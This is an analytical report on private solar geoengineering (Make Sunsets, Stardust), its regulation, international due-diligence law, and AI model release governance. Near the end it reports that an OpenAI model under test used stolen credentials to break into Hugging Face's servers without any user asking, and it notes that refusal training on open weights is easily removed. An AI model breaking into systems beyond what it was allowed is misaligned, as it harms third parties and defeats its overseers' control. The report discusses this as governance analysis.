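Luke Iseman launched his first two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, in April 2022, six months before he incorporated Make Sunsets. *A startup says it's begun releasing particles into the atmosphere* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) reported that he had pumped in a few grams of sulphur dioxide and what he estimated was enough helium to carry the balloons to the stratosphere, where he expected them to burst. He acknowledged that he had not sought any approvals. The balloons carried no instruments, so nobody can check whether the gas reached the stratosphere, but he later called the release "likely the first time someone intentionally put sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere", according to *confronting our new reality* (2024).

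Iseman and his co-founder, Andrew Song, planned another launch in Mexico but switched to the United States, where a balloon came down in a cow pasture near Stockton, California, according to Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky*. By April 2025 they were launching from California and Nevada and using a camper van as their main office, Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* reported.

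Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits", each of which pays for the release of one gram of sulphur dioxide. The company claims that one gram offsets the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for one year. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so offsetting a tonne for a hundred years would take a hundred credits. The company at first charged $10 per credit, but it sold the 1,700 credits for one later launch for $2,200, or about $1.29 each. At those prices, offsetting a tonne for a century costs between $129 and $1,000, and it works only if someone keeps launching balloons throughout that time.

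The claim that one gram of sulphur dioxide offsets one tonne of carbon dioxide is optimistic. By the IPCC's central estimate, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If the company were right, a trillion grams (a million tonnes) of sulphur dioxide a year, half of it sulphur by weight, would cancel that warming. Horton and colleagues estimate that a degree of cooling takes one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year, so half a million tonnes would cool the planet by 0.05°C to 0.5°C. The claim could therefore be anywhere from about right to about nine times too generous.

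Make Sunsets has released very little sulphur dioxide. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* puts the total at more than 140 kilograms from more than 160 balloons since February 2023. The company later counted 213 balloons, according to LatestLY. Iseman said in 2025 that his largest balloons held less than 2 kilograms, so multiplying 2 kilograms by the number of balloons gives a generous upper estimate. The table compares these totals with one million tonnes of sulphur, the low end of Horton and colleagues' yearly range.

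| Basis for the total | Sulphur dioxide | Sulphur | One million tonnes is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's report to the EPA, May 2025 | about 100 kg | about 50 kg | 20 million |
| More than 160 balloons | 140 kg | 70 kg | 14 million |
| 213 balloons with 2 kg each | 426 kg | 213 kg | 5 million |

Iseman defends the work by pointing to the small amounts involved. He says a plane flying from San Francisco to New York emits over 6 kilograms of sulphur dioxide, so about 23 such flights would emit 140 kilograms. The comparison is a good response to concerns about air pollution, but it would not reassure customers who paid to cool the planet. The climate scientist Jim Haywood told Sustainable Brands that the work was "not credible" and that the founders were "provocateurs".

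Green Prophet may run out of money before it can grow. In December 2026 it reported that it had 13 months of cash left. It had $527,318 in the bank, so it was spending about $40,600 a month more than it earned. At $1.29 a credit, it would have to sell about 31,000 more credits a month to break even. It had sold 128,000 in the 26 months to April 2025, or about 4,900 a month.

### Stardust's offer to governments

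Stardust is far better funded. The physicists Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman founded it in 2023, and it has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by Lowercarbon Capital in 2025, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Sanborn and Sapinski calculated in *Qui finance et qui paie* (2026) that this round equalled all other known funding for solar geoengineering that year. Stardust is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters outside Tel Aviv, so both the United States and Israel could be its home state.

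The company wants governments to pay it to make, spread and monitor reflective particles. According to *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026), it told investors in a 2023 presentation that full-scale deployment could begin as soon as 2035 and bring in about $1.5 billion a year, but it says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. The $10 billion in Green Prophet's title is at the low end of the estimates for cooling by one degree for one year.

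Until May 2026, scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could study Stardust's technology. That month the company posted six papers, none yet peer-reviewed. Its first particle is a sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, half a thousandth of a millimetre across, with a water-repellent coating that prevents clumping. Aircraft would release it about 18 kilometres up. A second version has a core of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone. The company says the first particle could reflect up to 1% of incoming sunlight and the second more than that, according to Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*.

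A new material might avoid some side effects of sulphur, which warms the stratosphere and damages the ozone layer. In Stardust's laboratory tests, the silica took up very little of the gases that affect ozone. But Ali Akherati, a scientist at the research organisation Reflective, pointed out in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling* that the company had measured this at room temperature. In the stratosphere, sulphuric acid would condense on the particles and give them a surface much like that of the sulphur droplets they are meant to replace.

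David Keith liked the work on coatings, but thought Stardust was still a few orders of magnitude away from spreading the particles well enough for practical use. He saw no risk-based reason to start with anything other than sulphur, because scientists understand its dangers far better. Sandro Vattioni, who studies solid particles at ETH Zurich, was more open to new materials. He thought their main advantage would be that they heat the stratosphere less, and that Stardust had focused too much on surface chemistry.

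It is less clear whether Stardust has tested anything outdoors. The 2023 presentation mentioned outdoor experiments with "test particles" at low altitude. The company told SRM360 that it was checking its measuring equipment with commercially available materials, such as the white smoke used in air shows, and that it does not consider these checks geoengineering experiments. SRM360's *Stardust* also describes reports of a plan to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet and mix it with the particles on board, without releasing them. According to later reporting, the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

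In June 2026 the company was still doing laboratory work and had applied for a patent, according to WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026). In December, Spector and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools needed for any decision about deployment.

### Mexico's announcement

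In January 2023, after press reports about the launches in Baja California, the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering. Mexico does not seem to have followed the announcement with a binding rule, although LatestLY and others describe it as a ban. More than two years later, SRM360 still called it an announcement and knew of nothing further. Mexico could also cite the 2010 request by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, but that was not binding either. Without a law or regulation behind the announcement, a Mexican court would have little basis for punishing a company that ignored it.

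Mexico's announcement may have achieved its immediate purpose, since Make Sunsets moved its launches elsewhere. But it gave Mexico no power to stop a balloon released in California from leaving particles over Mexico.

American officials later overstated the Mexican measure. In a press release, the EPA (2025) wrote that Make Sunsets was "already banned in Mexico". Mexico had announced a prohibition on solar geoengineering that would apply to everyone there, and had not singled out the company. Inside Climate News repeated the EPA's claim, then removed it and reported that the agency had corrected its mistake.

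### The EPA's inquiry

The press release announced a demand for information, which the EPA sent to Make Sunsets on 15 April 2025. The agency used a section of the Clean Air Act that lets it require facilities to describe their operations, and gave the company 30 days to reply. Its questions included how high the balloons released their gas and whether any had burst on the ground. Iseman told Inside Climate News that one had burst on the ground after hitting a barbed-wire fence in Mexico.

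Make Sunsets replied with its total. In July 2025 the EPA said it was reviewing whether it had authority to halt the releases, whether it would need new powers from Congress, or whether another agency should take the lead. The company was still launching balloons in February 2026, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

The Clean Air Act is not well suited to regulating solar geoengineering start-ups. The EPA has regulated sulphur dioxide since 1971 because breathing it can make people ill and because it causes acid rain. Both harms come from much larger quantities near the ground, whereas Make Sunsets releases a kilogram or two at a time more than 20 kilometres up. David Bookbinder of the Environmental Integrity Project, an American campaign group, said the company could continue for a hundred years without matching two days of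 emissions from an industrial facility. He called the EPA's demand "ridiculous", coming from an agency that had announced 31 measures to loosen environmental rules a month earlier.

In 2026 Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, told reporters that the more a company released, the more clearly it might be breaking the Act, according to The Lion's *'Terrible idea'*. He called geoengineering a "terrible idea" but said that only one entity was doing it, and was "doing almost none of it".

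This is a reasonable way to spend an enforcement budget, but it leaves companies to guess how large a release would be illegal. It also means the agency would probably act only after a release had grown. Delay would do less harm here than with a virus, because the particles do not last long once releases stop.

### Reporting without permission

The clearest federal duty for solar geoengineering start-ups is still to report their activities. The 1972 weather modification law predates these companies, but its regulations explicitly cover "modifying the solar radiation exchange of the earth or clouds" by releasing gases or dusts, according to the EPA's *Additional Resources*. Make Sunsets says it reports all its releases to NOAA. The duty applies only to activities in the United States, so it would not have covered the first launches in Mexico.

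In March 2024, Bookbinder and others petitioned NOAA to require reports from Americans who act abroad and from sellers of cooling credits. They also asked for a strategy to regulate future solar geoengineering. A year later, Bookbinder had heard of no result. He worried less about Make Sunsets than about someone who might one day send up tons of material with no rule to stop them.

In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office found errors in more than half of the filed reports, which drew some attention to these gaps. The House science committee then asked NOAA for a briefing on how it oversees geoengineering. Better reports would help other countries learn of a release, but NOAA would still have no power to refuse it, and a company could meet the reporting duty in full and launch as planned.

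### Why a state ban can't follow the balloon

By the spring of 2025, legislators in 31 states had proposed bans on solar geoengineering, but only Tennessee had adopted one. Florida has since followed. Both states can punish people who release particles within their borders, but they can do nothing about a balloon launched in Nevada, although winds in the stratosphere may carry its particles over both.

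Make Sunsets can move easily because it needs only balloons, gas and an open field. It has launched from Baja California, California and Nevada, where Tennessee's and Florida's bans do not apply. If Nevada banned the launches too, the company could drive to another state at the cost of some extra petrol. The effect on the climate would be the same wherever in the region it launched.

A ban could inconvenience a company with a fleet of aircraft more, because the aircraft would need long runways at particular latitudes. Smith and Wagner placed some of their bases near 30 degrees north, which is about the latitude of northern Florida. But Houston is at almost the same latitude, so losing Florida would not stop such a company.

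In February 2026 Greg Steube, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced H.R. 7452, which would prohibit weather modification nationwide. If Congress passed it, Make Sunsets could no longer avoid state bans by moving to another state. The company could still return to Mexico, where it began and where no binding rule seems to prohibit its releases, unless American law also punished Americans for releases abroad.

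A broad ban on weather modification would also end cloud seeding, which farmers and water agencies use to get more rain or less hail. Hannah Safford, a former White House climate adviser, told Hiar that American governments had shown more interest in banning climate science than in governing new technology thoughtfully. She warned that this left room for other countries, companies and individuals to go first.

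### The case for a private developer

Stardust's best argument is Yedvab's warning to Marcus, in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, that the worst outcome would be for governments to decide in ten years that they needed to reflect sunlight and then find that nobody had finished the research. The concern is realistic, since Smith and Wagner expected a suitable aircraft alone to take seven years. A government that waited for an emergency might then use whatever was available, with little idea of its side effects.

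Governments have done little to prepare. Less than 12% of the funders that Sanborn and Sapinski identified for 2020 to 2025 were governments, while just over 20% were private investors. The US government does no outdoor testing, and as of July 2025 NOAA was the only federal agency with funding specifically for solar geoengineering research. Quentin Scott of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, who thinks companies should not alter the world's sunlight, told SRM360 that this lack of public research had let private actors shape the field.

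Stardust can also claim more restraint than Make Sunsets, because its leaders say they would allow the technology to be used only if a national government had decided it was safe and necessary. But one government's decision would not mean that anyone else had agreed. If the United States hired Stardust to cool the planet, the people of India and Brazil would have no more say than if Stardust had acted alone.

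One of Stardust's papers proposes adding an identifiable signature to the particles so that other countries could trace them to their source. This would help a country that suspected a Stardust customer of releasing more than an agreed amount, but it would not identify a rival who used ordinary sulphur.

### Secrecy, profit and rules of its own

In April 2026 Stardust published a set of principles as a "voluntary code of conduct" and a 14-page proposal for the whole field. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the proposal asks researchers to use materials that are safe for people and the environment, build systems that they can scale up or down, and develop precise monitoring. In a comment published in *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* (Irvine, 2026), Yedvab promised to disclose the particles' composition and open the work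 to independent validation.

Few critics object to the principles themselves. *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM*, a statement by Talati's organisation, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, criticises Stardust for writing its own principles, publishing them after years of development, and having no independent check on whether it follows them. The Alliance fears that debate about whether Stardust meets its own standards will replace debate about who should set them. It is working with other groups on a system of independent research rules, but that system is also voluntary.

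Six weeks later, Stardust kept part of its promise by disclosing details of its particles. Experts disagreed about how much credit it deserved. Yvette Ramos and Filipe Duarte Santos of the University of Lisbon found the level of detail unusual for a company seeking patents. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, answered that transparency "is not about releasing PDFs when it suits you". He wanted full clarity about funding, aims and plans, so that a company could not hide results that hurt its prospects.

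That concern applies to many companies that test their own products, but the profit motive is a particular problem for Stardust because its investors can expect little return unless a government deploys the particles. A finding that sulphur was safer, or that nobody should use either material, would ruin the company even though it would be useful to the world. DW also reported that Stardust has worked with a law firm to lobby the US government, which adds to the worry. Yedvab said the company had been informing policymakers about its work and the need for robust oversight. It could be doing both, since a company that hopes for government contracts may welcome rules that it can meet and its rivals cannot.

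Corporate law might restrain solar geoengineering start-ups a little. Stardust is a Delaware company, and according to Geoengineering News, an article by Luis Armando Martínez argues that the state's rules on directors' duties could become an important check on private stratospheric aerosol injection. Shareholders might be able to sue directors who ignored a serious danger. But these duties protect the company and its investors, so a farmer abroad who lost a harvest could not rely on them.

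Some opponents want to end solar geoengineering research rather than govern it. Hundreds of academics have signed a call for governments to agree not to use the technology and to stop funding its development. Bruggink, Low and colleagues, who belong to that campaign, asked in *Solar geoengineering for profit* why advocates of geoengineering research were surprised when investors arrived. The field has still grown, and in October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. They remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

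A few governments have begun to fund their own research and assessments. Britain's research agency ARIA opened a call in 2026 that offers £10,000 to £500,000 for early-stage projects, including exploratory work on solar geoengineering, and excludes commercial products. India's policy think tank NITI Aayog has set up a working group to assess the risks and draft rules. ARIA's grants are small compared with Stardust's $75 million. But a government with its own scientists could check a company's claims before buying anything. It could also study sulphur, which Stardust has little reason to study because no company can patent it.

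## What does international law require of a private deployer and its home state?

International law places its duties mainly on states and requires very little of a private deployer directly. If a foreign company's release harms a country's people, their government usually has to take its complaint to the company's home state. That state has a duty of due diligence, which means it must take reasonable measures to prevent serious harm abroad but does not have to succeed. The rule grew out of a dispute about smoke from one factory and is much harder to apply to a drought on the other side of an ocean.

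### The smelter at Trail

In the 1930s a private company ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington state. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), part of the United Nations' series of arbitration reports, contains the treaty and the two awards that settled the dispute. In the 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932 and to let three arbitrators decide the rest.

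In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States another $78,000, all of it for damage to land and timber. They found no proof that the fumes had harmed livestock or buildings. They also rejected a claim for businesses that had lost trade because local people had become poorer, calling such losses "too indirect, remote, and uncertain".

The final award, in 1941, made the case famous by holding that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international case about air pollution, so they relied mostly on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states.

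The Trail Smelter tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and ordered permanent controls on its operation. An earlier, temporary order had limited the smelter to 100 tons of sulphur a day in the weeks when crops were most sensitive. Even that daily limit was over a thousand times the total sulphur carried by Make Sunsets' first 160 balloons.

In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States had advantages that few affected states would share. Canada had accepted responsibility by treaty before the arbitrators met. The fumes came from one large plant in a narrow valley, and scientists tracked them for years with recorders, balloons and aeroplanes. Even so, the final award came almost six years after the treaty.

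### From one valley to a general duty

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, traced how this duty developed. The duty first covered fumes that crossed into a neighbouring state. By 1996 the court had extended it to the environment of any other state and of areas beyond national control, such as the high seas. The duty is now part of customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. It therefore applies even to a state that has signed no treaty on the subject.

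The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out a procedure for meeting the duty. The home state would require authorisation for the activity, assess the possible harm, and notify and consult the affected state. If the two states could not agree, the home state could still let the activity go ahead, but it would have to take the other's interests into account. The Institut de Droit International notes that on the high seas the articles cover only injury to other countries' ships and platforms.

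In 2006 the Commission added principles on compensation for harm that happens despite these precautions. Under them, the home state should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate payment, normally by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring insurance or other financial security. An earlier draft of the principles appears in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006), which the treaty's secretariat prepared for talks on liability for damage from genetically modified organisms.

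Compulsory insurance could restrain a small company more than liability alone. A company the size of Make Sunsets could not pay for the damage from a serious drought, but an insurer would have to set a premium for that risk in advance.

Neither the articles nor the principles are a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of the articles.

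The ICJ was clearest about private actors in its 2025 opinion. Due diligence requires a state to have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and to apply them to private operators as well as public ones. A state that fails to regulate a company breaches its own duty, so nobody has to prove that the company acted on the state's behalf. The court expects more from a state when the possible harm is more likely or more serious, and when the state has more money and expertise. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", a phrase the ICJ took from a 2011 opinion about seabed mining.

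An advisory opinion is not binding, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out, but it carries weight because it gives the court's interpretation of law that binds states. The table shows the legal force of each text.

| Text | Whom it binds | What it means for a private deployer's home state |
|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter awards (1938, 1941) | The United States and Canada, in that dispute | A precedent that a state can be responsible for a private company's fumes |
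| Customary duty to prevent harm | All states | It must use due diligence |
| Articles on prevention (2001) | Nobody, except where they repeat customary law | It should authorise, assess, notify and consult |
| Principles on compensation (2006) | Nobody, except where they repeat customary law | It should make sure that victims are paid |
| ICJ climate opinion (2025) | Nobody formally | It must regulate private operators and enforce the rules |

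### A drought in state B

Suppose a firm based in state A flies tanker aircraft over the high seas, eventually releasing a million tonnes of sulphur a year, which Smith and Wagner estimate would cause about 0.2°C of cooling. Then the rains fail in state B, and its government blames the firm.

B can easily connect the case to A by complaining that A failed to regulate the firm's flights, even though the flights are not acts of A. A's duty still applies if the firm releases the sulphur over the high seas, because it covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control wherever the harm is felt. The connection would be harder to make if the firm had registered its aircraft in one country and flown them from another. Each government could then say that the others should have acted, although the ICJ has held that an injured state may pursue each responsible state separately.

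B must also show a risk of significant harm. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) defines "significant" as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. A has no duty to stop a balloon release of a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide, which would not meet this test, but a million tonnes a year probably would. The ICJ considers the probability and severity of harm together, and scientists have published warnings that stratospheric aerosols could shift rainfall. A did not need to foresee that the drought would strike B in particular. A could hardly claim ignorance of the flights, since even civilian observers abroad could detect a programme of that size.

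B must next show that A was careless. If A had a permit system, studied the release, told B about it and reasonably judged the risk to be low, it met its duty even though the drought followed. But if A required only a report and had no power to refuse, as in the United States, B would have a strong case because A had little means of enforcement.

A's best answer would be that the firm was reducing a danger. The ICJ set a "stringent" standard for greenhouse gases partly because the science of their harm is well established. The science of stratospheric aerosol injection is much less certain, and the release was meant to limit warming. But the court also warned that a measure against climate change could itself create a risk of significant harm abroad, and it expected states to use risky technologies "with prudence and caution". A would therefore find it difficult to argue that good intentions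 were enough.

### Proving the cause

B can show that A broke its duty without proving what caused the drought, because the ICJ treats a breach as wrongful whether or not it does damage. B does need that proof to obtain compensation, because the court requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. B's claim is most likely to fail on this requirement.

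Suppose B had a 10% chance each year of a drought this severe before the release, and climate models put the chance at 12% with the aerosols. The release would then account for two in every twelve such droughts, so the probability that it caused this one would be about 17%. The release would be the more likely explanation only if it more than doubled the yearly chance, to over 20%.

The models would also give conflicting results. Greenhouse warming changes rainfall too, so A could argue that B's drought would have been even worse without the cooling. No instrument can measure how much rain B would otherwise have received, whereas a recorder at Trail could measure the gas as it reached an American farm.

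The ICJ allows compensation for harm with several causes, and if the exact extent of the damage is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a lump sum it considers fair. This would help B if it had proved the cause but could not value every lost field. However, the ICJ refused to presume a causal link. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Judge Nolte cautioned in a separate declaration that science cannot determine the extent of a state's wrongdoing.

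Even if B succeeded, it might recover only part of its losses. Under the approach taken in the Trail Smelter arbitration, compensation would cover ruined crops but not the sales shopkeepers lost because their customers had less money.

### Finding a court and a remedy

B may never get to argue about causes, because the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and neither China nor Russia has one. A state can also withdraw its acceptance after being sued. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over nuclear tests in the Pacific, and France ended its acceptance the following January. The court closed both cases without ruling on the fallout, because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

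If A and B have both joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, B could also try to take A to a tribunal under the Convention, which lets one party do this over many disputes without asking again for the other's consent. B would argue that aerosols falling into the ocean are marine pollution, which the Convention defines as harmful substances or energy that people put into the sea directly or indirectly. The ICJ accepted this argument for greenhouse gases. But B's crops failed for lack of rain, so a tribunal might decide that the dispute had too little to do with the sea.

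If B found a court, it would have a better chance of stopping the flights than of winning compensation. A state must end a continuing breach of its duty, which could oblige A to ground the aircraft or revoke the firm's permit. B would not have to prove that the firm caused the drought. Stopping the flights would also be effective because the particles do not last, although after decades of heavy use a court would have to consider the risk of termination shock.

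Other countries could help B ask for such an order. The ICJ held that states owe the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm to the whole international community, at least for greenhouse gas emissions. Any state may therefore demand that a breach stop, even if the breach hasn't harmed it, but an unharmed state can't claim compensation for itself. This matters for affected states that are too poor or too dependent on A to bring a case themselves.

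### Why space is different

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty goes much further than the general duty. Its parties are responsible for their national activities in space even when private companies carry them out, and must authorise and continually supervise those companies. A 1972 convention adds that a launching state is liable, without proof of fault, for damage its space object causes on the ground. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.

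If the firm had cooled B with mirrors in orbit, B would not have to show that A had been careless. B would still have to prove that the mirrors caused the drought, and a tribunal might doubt whether the convention covers a change in the weather.

Despite the rule on authorisation, Swarm Technologies launched four satellites from India in January 2018 after the American regulator, the FCC, had refused to license them. Each was a quarter of the size of a standard miniature satellite, according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. The FCC was concerned that American sensors could not routinely detect anything so small, Gizmodo reported. Operators from any country might then be unable to avoid a collision.

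Swarm was fined $900,000, admitted that it had acted unlawfully, and accepted a five-year compliance plan. For three of those years, it had to send the FCC reports before its launches (Fortune, 2018). The FCC also warned the rest of the industry that licences were mandatory, and later included the case in a presentation to the UN's space lawyers on how the United States enforces its rules. But the company suffered little lasting harm. By the time of the settlement, the FCC had already authorised it to launch three more satellites.

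The treaty did not prevent the launch, but it made clear which governments were answerable. If one of the satellites had injured someone in a third country, India would have been liable because the launch took place there. The United States might also have been liable, even though it had refused permission. This potential liability gives every government involved a financial reason to check a private operator's papers. No treaty gives a country that hosts stratospheric flights the same incentive.

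Reflect Orbital's mirror may be a harder case because the FCC has disclaimed authority over it. The treaty requires each state to supervise its companies' activities but lets the state choose which agency does so. Unless another American agency oversees the mirror, it is doubtful that the United States is meeting its obligation.

### When one state says yes

Swarm acted against its home state's decision, whereas The Metals Company has looked for a state that would give it permission. This Canadian company wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, mining the seabed beyond national waters requires a contract with the Convention's regulator, the International Seabed Authority (ISA). The United States never joined the Convention, and a 1980 American law lets the country's ocean agency, NOAA, issue its own licences.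 The company has applied to NOAA through an American subsidiary.

The US government has encouraged it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews, and in January 2026 the agency began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). NOAA has already certified one of the company's exploration applications. Two conservation groups sued over that decision on 30 September 2026, saying the agency had withheld all the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

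In November 2026, the company still had no commercial mining permit. It expected NOAA to decide on its combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). A favourable decision would only certify the application, and NOAA would then have to study the environmental impact and invite more public comments. Amanda van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter post that favours the company, reports that a senior NOAA official promised the first mining permit within 12 months.

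The United States argues that mining the deep seabed is one of the "freedoms of the high seas", like fishing or navigation, as long as a country shows reasonable regard for the interests of others. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, quote a NOAA spokeswoman making this argument and an environmental lawyer, Lori Osmundsen, who says that American permits would be "a direct affront to multilateral ocean governance".

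The Convention does not bind the United States as a treaty, because the United States has refused to join it. Critics therefore have to argue that the rule against mining without the ISA's approval has become customary law. The Convention's wide membership supports that argument, but the United States has objected to the mining rules from the beginning, and a state that objects consistently while a custom is forming is usually not bound by it.

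The customary duty to prevent harm is harder for the United States to avoid, because it covers areas beyond national control and binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. Due diligence would require NOAA to assess the damage that mining might do and take reasonable measures to limit it. If the agency did this properly, it could authorise the mining without the agreement of any other country, including the 46 that have called for the industry to slow down or stop.

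A second licensing authority also creates conflicts over who may mine where. Alberts and Alegría found that companies had sought or received American rights to an area about half as large as all the ISA's mining areas in that part of the Pacific. Some of it overlaps areas the ISA has already contracted to others or reserved to benefit developing countries. Two companies could therefore hold permits for the same nodules from different authorities, and each could claim the other was mining illegally.

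American permission would protect The Metals Company from American regulators, but the company still depends on other countries. It has said that it may use existing processing plants overseas, and parties to the Convention must not recognise mining rights acquired outside the ISA's system. A government that let such a plant accept the nodules could face a complaint from other parties. Canada, the parent company's home, is also a party. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes mounting legal risks for companies that mine under American authority.

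### Does the duty cover AI developers?

Courts developed the duty of due diligence largely in environmental cases, and it is unclear whether the duty also requires a government to control what AI developers release. The broadest argument that it does rests on a 1949 ICJ ruling about two British warships damaged by mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights, a rule that is not limited to pollution. If a government knew that a developer was about to release a model that would help criminals shut down hospitals abroad, it would be hard to explain why the rule should not apply to software.

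On this view, much of the 2025 opinion would also apply to AI. The home state would need laws that cover private developers and a way to enforce them. It would have to assess dangerous capabilities before a release and take more care as the possible harm grew. Uncertainty about the danger would not excuse it from acting.

The opposing argument is that an environmental rule should not be extended this far. The 2001 articles require physical consequences, whereas a model usually does damage only after a user decides how to use it. The Trail Smelter tribunal rejected much shorter causal chains. The ICJ demanded so much of states partly because climate scientists widely agree about the harm from greenhouse gases, but AI researchers disagree about how dangerous present and future models are.

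Governments disagree about whether the nearest existing rule, which concerns cyberattacks, is binding. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries agreed at the United Nations that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but they called this a voluntary norm. The Netherlands said in 2019 that due diligence in cyberspace was a legal obligation. Britain disagreed in 2021, saying that states had not yet done enough to establish such a rule. A rule becomes customary law only if states generally accept it as binding, so this disagreement weakens any claim that states already owe one another due diligence over AI.

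The argument for a duty is stronger when a government learns of a particular danger that it can still stop. If another country reports that criminals are using a hosted AI service to attack its hospitals, the developer's home state can order the company to cut them off, and even a narrow version of the 1949 rule could require it to do so. With an open-weight release, the home state would have to act before publication, when it might know only that some users could do harm. Governments disagree about this preventive duty. After publication, any duty to stop the model's misuse would fall mainly on the countries where the users live.

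## How does releasing a powerful AI model differ from releasing a substance or an organism?

Like a released virus, a published AI model can't be recalled once copies have spread. But a model does nothing until someone runs it, most users do harmless things with it, and some use it to defend themselves. The harm from a release depends largely on what a small share of users do with the model, and on whether they could have done the same damage without it.

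### What can the developer still do?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges AI releases from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights (the model's parameters) in between. These kinds of release differ most in what the developer can do after something goes wrong.

Besides limiting or withdrawing access, a developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and fix a weakness for every user at once. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers using one of its models. Anthropic banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can take such steps only if it notices the misuse.

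A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of these controls. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but criminals can ignore it. It cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, although it might arrange some monitoring with companies that host the model for others. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch. It can also ask websites to take the files down, which would slow new downloads. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that this would not affect existing copies, which users can pass directly to one another.

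A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it. Users who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute. Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. Critics of these methods say that they weaken the model's useful abilities or that users can still get around them, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

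Some AI systems, called agents, use tools to run code, send messages or log in to other computers. Harm from an agent can come from the deployment itself, as it does with sulphur or a virus. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI model used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI later reported. No user had asked for the break-in. A developer can at any time stop an agent that it runs itself, but it cannot stop one that someone else runs on published weights. In both cases, it cannot undo what the agent has already done to other people's computers.

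### GPT-2, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published four versions over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Meanwhile, it watched public forums and worked with four outside research groups. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no clear case of it. They acknowledged that they could not see what well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers were doing.

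During those nine months, a student in Munich and students at Brown University independently rebuilt the model. The Munich student decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published theirs, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work because motivated people could replicate the model. Staging the release gave others time to prepare, but OpenAI did not control how much.

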